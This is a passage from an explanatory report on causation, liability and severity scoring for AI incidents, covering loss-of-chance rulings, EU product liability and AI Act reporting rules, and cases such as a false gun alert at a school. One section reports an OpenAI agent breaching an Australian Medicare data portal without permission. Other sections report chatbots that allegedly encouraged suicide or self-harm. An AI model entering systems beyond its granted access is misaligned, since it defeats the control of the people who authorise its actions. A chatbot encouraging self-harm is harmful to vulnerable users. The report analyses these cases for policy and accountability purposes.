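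Brachtenbach wanted evidence about Herskovits himself, such as the size and position of his tumour. This evidence is worth looking for, but it may not exist, sometimes because the defendant failed to do the tests that would have provided it.

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out how to calculate the award. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of stomach trouble for years before his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, ordered the scans that revealed stomach cancer. The calculation has five steps:

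1. Work out full compensation for the death, for example $600,000.
2. Estimate the patient's chance of survival just before the doctor's mistake, for example 45%.
3. Estimate the chance that remained after it, for example 15%.
4. Subtract the second chance from the first, which gives 30 percentage points.
5. Multiply full compensation by that figure. The award is $180,000.

In Matsuyama's case, the jury set full compensation at $875,000 and his chance of survival before the mistake at 37.5%, so it awarded $328,125 for the lost chance. The trial judge had left out steps 3 and 4, so the award assumed that the mistake had reduced his chance to zero. Witnesses had put his remaining chance at up to 5%.
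Subtracting the full 5% would have lowered the award to $284,375, but the defendants did not object in time.

Birnbaum argued that the loss-of-chance doctrine weakens the standard of proof. The court answered that the claimant still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor reduced the patient's chance of a better outcome. It added that it is arbitrary to compensate a patient who had a 51% chance in full and one who had a 49% chance not at all, and that such a rule does little to deter careless treatment of very ill people.

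The court's formula gives the right total only if survivors are paid too. Of 100 patients like the one in the example, 45 would have survived with proper care and 15 survive despite the mistake. The mistake therefore costs 30 lives, worth $18 million at $600,000 each. Paying $180,000 to all 100 patients or their families comes to exactly that. But if only the 85 bereaved families sue, they receive $15.3 million. To cover the full loss, each would need 30/85 of $600,000, or about $212,000. (This assumes that the mistake didn't save anyone.)

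### Why the House of Lords refused

*Gregg v. Scott* concerned a patient who was still alive. In 1994 Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor carelessly told him it was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed treatment by nine months. According to the evidence, this reduced his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two.

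Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that losing a 45% chance of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55% chance. He argued that if the law didn't recognize this, doctors could breach their duty to patients with poor prospects without consequences. He also pointed out that English courts already award damages for some lost chances. A client whose solicitor misses the deadline for filing a lawsuit can recover the value of the chance of winning it, even if that chance was below 50%.

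Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, replied that the law treats physical events as having definite causes. Either Gregg's cancer would have responded to earlier treatment or it wouldn't, and when nobody knows, the person with the burden of proof loses. The Lords had reasoned similarly in an earlier case about a boy who injured his hip falling from a tree. A hospital missed the injury for five days, and there was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. The Lords refused to award damages for that chance because the fall had probably already made the damage inevitable. Hoffmann also thought that compensating people for lost chances would cost insurers and the National Health Service so much that the decision should be left to Parliament.

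His point about causes explains why Gregg could not prove his own loss, but it is a weak reason for ignoring losses across many patients. If an AI tool delayed treatment for 100 people with Gregg's prospects, about 17 of them would lose ten years of healthy life as a result. Those losses are just as real if the biology of each tumour had already determined who the 17 would be.

Baroness Hale, also in the majority, made the stronger objection that if courts pay for lost chances, they should logically also do so when the chance is above 50%. Many people who now receive full compensation would then get less. If claimants can instead choose whichever rule suits them, which she described as "heads you lose everything, tails I win something", defendants will pay too much overall.

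Massachusetts has this mixed system. Under *Loss of Chance*, a jury instruction on the state's website, jurors consider the lost chance only if they decide that the negligence did not cause the death. The table compares the possible rules for two groups of 100 bereaved families. Its unit is one full award.

| Chance that the error caused each death | Deaths caused | All or nothing | Every claim in proportion | Mixed system |
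|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 90 | 130 |

Only proportional payment matches the harm in both groups. The all-or-nothing rule comes close in total, but only by giving the first group's money to the second. The mixed system overcharges the defendant by 40 awards, though every family receives payment.

A chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain to rest at home might deprive the patient of a 40% chance of survival, as in the earlier example. An English court would probably award nothing for the death. The Massachusetts court limited its rule to medical negligence, and it is unclear whether that could include a company whose product gives medical advice.

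### Easier proof under the EU directive

The European Union has tried to make causation easier to prove with its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers products that go on sale or into service after that date, so the old rules will still apply to many existing products. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

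The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. DataGuidance explains that if a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially changes a product, the law treats it as newly put on the market at that point.

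A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. For an AI tool, that evidence might include logs, test results and records of earlier errors. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

Courts must also presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

- They presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence that it had to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
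- They presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
- They can presume either or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises this rule.

Suppose a fault makes a scanning tool skip part of each image, and a patient dies of a tumour in the skipped part. Late diagnosis is the typical result of such a fault, so a court could presume that the fault caused the death. The manufacturer would then have to show that the patient would have died anyway. If the medical evidence is missing or unclear, the family would win a case that it would have lost without the presumption.

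The presumption helps claimants less when good statistics exist. If the manufacturer can show that 70% of similar patients die even with prompt treatment, a court may well decide that this disproves the causal link. Across 100 such patients, about 30 avoidable deaths could again go uncompensated unless national law allows compensation for lost chances.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the wages a qualified applicant loses when a screening tool wrongly rejects her. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output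 caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims for purely financial loss still depend on each country's rules.

### Which product to compare with

No tool finds every tumour, so a missed tumour doesn't prove that a tool was defective. A court needs a standard for how good the tool should have been, which is the baseline problem again.

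Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. Many American courts instead require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the risk. Some states, including California, also allow claims based on what ordinary consumers expect.

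In a hypothetical case, a tool finds 900 of 1,000 tumours. A more sensitive setting would have found 50 more, but with 400 extra false alarms. An American court would ask whether that setting was reasonable given the false alarms. If it was, an expert could rerun a missed patient's scan at that setting to see whether the tool finds the tumour. The court would then not have to treat each of the 100 missed patients as having had a 50% chance of detection, but it would still have to estimate whether treatment would have worked.

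A European court would ask whether patients were entitled to a tool that finds more than 900 tumours. This test is easier for a family that can't afford to study the software and propose a better version. But if the court finds the tool defective without saying what an adequate one would have done, it has nothing definite to compare with the patient's actual outcome. It may therefore still need an alternative design to judge causation.

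American claimants may also have to show that software is a product, since courts there have disagreed. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over unsafe designs. Even if the bill passed, claimants would still have to show that a safer design would have changed the outcome.

### False matches that nobody saw

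Some AI errors remain in a database without affecting anyone. The US Supreme Court considered an automated error of this kind in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, added alerts to people's files if their names resembled names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. The software compared only first and last names, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2021), so it flagged many innocent people.

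Sergio Ramirez discovered his alert in 2011, when a Nissan dealership in California told him that he couldn't buy a car on credit because he was on a "terrorist list". He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021).

The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Federal courts can hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to other businesses in the seven months the case covered, and the Court held that those people could sue over the inaccurate alerts but the other 6,332 could not. The majority compared the error to defamation, which normally requires somebody other than the victim to see the false statement, and held that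 the risk that a report would be sent later was not enough for damages.

The Court didn't apply the but-for test to the 1,853 people's loans, so they didn't have to prove that a lender had refused them credit because of the alert. The Court treated sending out a false and damaging label as harmful in itself, even if a lender ignored it.

According to the Federalist Society, Justice Thomas argued in dissent that people had historically been able to sue simply because their private legal rights were violated. Congress had given consumers a right to reasonable care over the accuracy of their files, and TransUnion had violated that right for all 8,185 class members.

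The majority is right that the two groups fared differently. In the terms used earlier, most of the 6,332 alerts were near misses. But TransUnion's software treated everyone the same way, and whose report was sent out depended largely on who happened to apply for credit. If private claims for damages were the only penalty, the company would be liable for about 23% of the false alerts in the case. Regulators can address the rest if they can fine a company for careless matching without proof of individual harm.

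### Chatbots and people already at risk

Causation is also likely to be a central dispute in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have not yet tested these allegations.

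Defendants can argue that the person was already at risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

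An earlier risk of suicide doesn't show that a death would have happened anyway, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. A defendant can be liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse. A Californian with bipolar disorder makes this kind of claim in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He accepts that he already had delusions when he turned to ChatGPT, but alleges that the chatbot deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

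Statistics alone would rarely be enough for such a claim. Suppose using a chatbot raised the risk of death in some group from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The chatbot would then have caused one in three deaths among users, so each family would have a 33% chance of being right that it caused their relative's death. The risk would have to more than double for that chance to pass 50%. Loss of chance is unlikely to help in California, where claimants have filed many of these suits, because an appeal court there rejected it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

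Families usually have better evidence than statistics, because the conversations are on record. A transcript may show that someone intended to tell a parent and changed their mind after a reply from the chatbot, or that they had made a firm plan before they mentioned it to the chatbot. Investigators seldom have such a detailed record of what a friend or a website contributed.

The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If the comparison is with no chatbot at all, a lonely teenager might have talked to a parent or to nobody. Claimants who blame the design, as a mother does in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), need to compare the product with a version that had better safeguards. They could propose one that stops discussing suicide methods or alerts a parent, and try to show that it would probably have prevented the death. Engineers can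 rerun the conversation to see what a safer version would have written, but they can't see how the person would have responded.

Claimants who pass the but-for test may still lose because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of legal responsibility. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. They may decide in the chatbot cases whether a company that invites people to confide in its product has such a duty.

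Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. She was at risk before she asked, but on their account the medication was controlling that risk, so the obstacle doesn't arise in the same way. The causal dispute would then be about whether she would have reduced the dose anyway, and whether a slower schedule or a doctor's supervision would have saved her.

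## Scoring the severity of AI incidents

Regulators and researchers record some AI errors and grade their severity. The records help them find recurring faults and decide which to fix first. The grades usually depend on how much harm followed an error, and most schemes don't require an estimate of what would have happened without the error.

### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that the European Union tries to follow where it can. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property (including money), communities or the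 environment. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm of one of these kinds.

An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a tool misses a tumour, the miss is a hazard when a second radiologist catches the tumour in time, but a serious incident when nobody does and the patient dies as a result.

The definitions give no test for "leads to". If the tumour was already incurable on the day of the scan, one hospital could record a serious incident because a missed diagnosis came before a death, while another could record a hazard because the miss changed nothing. The word "indirectly" doesn't resolve this, because it allows other steps between the error and the harm without specifying how the error must be connected to them.

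A later OECD paper sets out what a report should contain. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, list 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system is related to the incident, and reporters can choose more than one answer:

- The direct links are that the system was the main cause, that it contributed, or that it failed to act on something it was expected to handle.
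- The indirect links are overreliance or deliberate misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law.

These answers describe how the system was involved, not how much difference it made. In the paper's example of overreliance, a physician accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggested. The tool's link to the harm still counts as indirect even if, without it, the physician would have chosen the right treatment and the patient would have been fine. A system can also be a "direct cause" when a second cause was about to do at least as much damage.

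Severity is another mandatory item, with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. These options cover both potential and actual harm. An optional item covers the steps needed to reproduce the incident, which could help an investigator rerun the system. However, none of the 29 items covers what would otherwise have happened.

### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in much the same words, including "directly or indirectly leads to", but it also makes reporting a legal duty. Under *Article 73* (2024), providers of high-risk AI systems must notify the national authorities once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". They have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody died. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus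 on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes a but-for test. The draft treats a malfunction or other incident as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In one of its examples of indirect causation, an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

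An incident's severity score depends a lot on how precisely the provider describes the "concrete form" of the harm. Suppose a tool misses tumours in 40 patients who all die. Prompt treatment would have cured 30% of them and given the rest a few more months.

The error caused all 40 deaths if the harm is defined as death on that particular day, but about 12 if it is defined as death from that cancer. Under the second definition, each patient would probably have died of the cancer anyway, so a provider that required a probability above 50% that the error caused the death would report none of them. The Act's phrase "reasonable likelihood" seems to set a lower threshold, which a 30% chance might meet.

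The test also has the usual problem with overdetermination, where each of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. If AI controllers from two providers each wrongly restarted a machine with a worker inside, each provider could truthfully say that its error made no difference, and a regulator might not hear about the death from either provider.

Some harmful errors fall outside the duty for other reasons. The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected mistakes by users. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a fatal miss by a scanning tool would normally fall under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. The Act's definition covers any breach of those laws, but the draft narrows it to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale.

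One rule does help establish whether the outcome would have been the same without the error. A provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a provider could replace a faulty model the day after a death, and nobody could rerun the original.

### Two severity scales

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT based the scale on a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and added measurable criteria for each level.

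The ratings cover reported harm, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A chatbot that misspells a name and a car that stops a few centimetres from a child could therefore get the same rating for physical harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET's taxonomy does separate harm that has occurred from harm that may occur later. The tracker's scale has no level or category for what would have happened without the AI, and the news stories behind many reports seldom cover it.

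Hospitals have graded medication errors for decades, and one of their scales handles near misses better. That scale, from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), sorts errors by whether they reached the patient and what followed.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
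| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | An error reached the patient, who needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm |
| E to G | An error may have contributed to temporary harm, a hospital stay or permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | An error may have contributed to the patient's death |

A forgotten dose counts as an error that reaches the patient, because the patient goes without the medicine. By analogy, if an AI tool missed a tumour, the error would reach the patient as soon as the hospital sent out a report saying there was no tumour.

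The phrase "may have contributed" lets a nurse file a report without working out whether the patient would have died anyway. This makes reporting easier, but the number of errors in category I isn't the number of deaths that errors caused. The index doesn't measure potential harm either. A pharmacist who catches a tenfold overdose of insulin and one who catches a vitamin pill meant for another patient would both record category B.

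### Thresholds tested on ten incidents

Governments also need rules for deciding which incidents deserve urgent attention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria and applies them to ten incidents, some of them only alleged. Five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and the other three were screened out.

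The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor. This was easy to establish for a spying campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code, but much harder for psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can say, for a single conversation, whether the harm would have occurred without the AI, so they grouped many conversations and assessed them as one incident.

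Grouping incidents deals with harms that are small individually but large in total. At the peak of one incident, people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, and the whole set 4 or 5. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion worth of property, and it has no rule for adding up incidents in this way.

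But grouping conversations doesn't show whether the AI caused the harm. The paper cites OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and it treats this as harm already happening. The figure doesn't show how many of those people would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. Some probably turned to it because they were already unwell. To estimate the harm ChatGPT causes, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar people who don't use chatbots or who use a version with stronger safeguards.

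The test also showed that the severity scale's level descriptions didn't cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. As a result, the deepfakes and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any. The criteria for the top group normally require level 4 on severity, but both incidents were placed there anyway, so the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgment for harms the scale didn't cover. MIT's tracker now has a category for psychological harm, but it still rates incidents one at a time.

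For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their fraud losses and raise an alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would report when signs of distress among its users rose abnormally. This avoids explaining each case, but a product that harmed people at a steady rate from its first day would never show a rise. A regulator would also need an estimate of how common the same signs are among people who don't use the product.

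### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert's AI gun-detection system, which was connected to the school's cameras, flagged the bag as a possible gun.

Several people then had a chance to correct the error. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school system's safety team, who saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal, who apparently didn't know the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. Omnilert later said the process had "functioned as intended".

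The existing schemes give quite different pictures of this case:

- Under the OECD's definitions, it is an incident if the boy's fear counts as harm to his health or the search violated his rights. Because the police could have shot him, a reporter might also tick "serious hazard". The system was a contributing factor, and human error was another link.
- Under the EU's draft guidance, a similar case in Europe would probably not be reportable, even if the law treated the camera as high-risk. Nobody died or suffered a serious injury, and a search of one boy is not a large-scale breach of rights. The provider could also blame an unexpected mistake by the principal.
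- On a scale like MIT's, physical harm would be negligible. The rating for psychological harm would depend on how much the news reports said about the boy's state of mind.
- On the NCC MERP index, the error would have been a B if everyone had known about the cancellation. Because it reached the boy, it would be at least a C, and an E if he needed treatment for the distress.

None of these results is wrong, but each mixes together what happened to the boy, how much of it the error caused, and what could have happened. Scoring the three separately is clearer.

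The actual harm was moderate. He had no reported injury, but armed police pointed guns at him, and he later said he no longer felt safe waiting outside after practice.

The counterfactual difference is how much of that harm he would have avoided without the error. Here it was all of the harm, because nobody had any other reason to call the police. The principal's mistake made just as much difference, since the police would not have come if she had known about the cancellation. Both errors were necessary for the harm, so an investigator shouldn't try to divide it between them by percentages.

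The potential harm was severe. If the boy had reached for his phone or an officer had panicked, he could have died.

### A breach with minor effects

An incident can also cause serious concern when both the actual harm and the counterfactual difference are small. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

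Those two judgments are consistent because the first is about actual harm and the second is partly about potential harm and conduct. An agent that enters a government health system without permission might do much more damage next time, with a different task or more access. A scale that graded only direct effects would put this breach near the bottom, alongside trivial errors, and would give a company a reason to wait three months before telling anyone.

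The same problem arises under the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI told the office about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and where these had affected the EU.

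### Recording three scores

An incident report could score actual harm, counterfactual difference and potential harm as none, minor, moderate or severe. Actual harm is how badly the affected people fared after the error, whatever the cause. Counterfactual difference is how much of that harm they would have avoided without the error, judged against a stated baseline. Potential harm is the worst that could have happened if one more thing had gone wrong.

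| Case | Actual harm | Counterfactual difference | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool misses a tumour that was already incurable | Severe | None | Severe, because the next tumour may be curable |
| Two screening tools each wrongly reject an applicant | Moderate | None for each error alone, moderate for both together | Moderate |
| The crisp packet | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |
| The Medicare breach | Minor | Minor | Severe |

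The best reason for separate scores is that people use them for different decisions. A family seeking compensation needs to know the counterfactual difference. An engineer deciding which fault to fix first should look mainly at potential harm and how often the fault occurs. If a hospital used only one severity score and it fell the next year, nobody could tell from the score alone whether the AI had made fewer dangerous errors or the staff had caught more of them.

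The evidence for each score also becomes available at a different time. The school system knew within minutes that an armed response to a false alert could have killed someone. Experts may take months to estimate whether earlier treatment would have saved a cancer patient, and they may never agree. If the scores are separate, a report can be released immediately with the second score marked "unknown". An earlier version of CSET's taxonomy let annotators rate severity as "unclear/unknown", and they did so for 16 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*.

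One good objection to the proposal is that three scores take longer to fill in than one, so busy staff may file fewer reports. To keep reporting simple, the OECD made only seven of its 29 items mandatory. Staff could reasonably score only the actual and potential harm at first and leave the counterfactual difference to an investigator.

Potential harm is also easy to exaggerate, because a reporter can imagine a way for almost any error to kill somebody. Counting only harm that would take at most one more failure helps, because the reporter has to name that failure. A frightened officer is a specific and believable example. But this limit would understate the danger of an error that needs two more failures to cause a disaster, if both are common. A second assessor could check the scores for the most serious cases.

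Newspapers and politicians might quote whichever score suited them, or add the three together. The sum would be meaningless because it would count the counterfactual difference twice, once on its own and once as part of the actual harm.

### When "it would have happened anyway" becomes an excuse

A company that expects an incident to score zero for counterfactual difference may decide it has nothing to report. This is the most serious objection, because the company usually makes that decision itself. Under the EU's draft guidance, the provider applies the but-for test before the authorities know about the incident. The provider also holds the logs and model that others would need to check its answer. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards first and have the least reason to report them.

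Leaving out errors that didn't change the outcome can hide a serious fault. If a tool missed 50 tumours in a year and 45 of them were incurable, its developer could honestly call those 45 errors harmless. But a regulator that heard about only the other five would badly underestimate how often the tool fails, and the next 50 tumours it misses might be curable.

The duty to report should depend on the error and its actual or potential harm, never on how much the outcome would have differed without the error. Courts similarly order a new trial for a structural error without requiring proof that it affected the outcome. Someone other than the provider should score the difference afterwards, and an unknown difference should not be scored as zero.

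This rule would produce many more reports, and the European Commission's draft warns against flooding authorities with information they don't need. Providers could report each case of severe potential harm individually and send regular totals for the rest. The EU already makes financial firms combine computer failures that share a root cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, also considers voluntary reporting channels alongside mandatory thresholds.

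Leaving out the counterfactual difference altogether would give developers a different reason not to report errors. If a database listed a death next to a product's name without mentioning that the patient was already incurable, the developer would look responsible for a death it didn't cause. A separate score for this difference lets the developer report the error without accepting that blame. The Commission has taken a step in this direction for general-purpose models by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

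Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, and a school system could do the same. Baltimore County's safety team could have filed a report as soon as it cancelled the alert. At that point the actual harm and the counterfactual difference were both zero, but the report could have prompted someone to check whether the principal knew about the cancellation.
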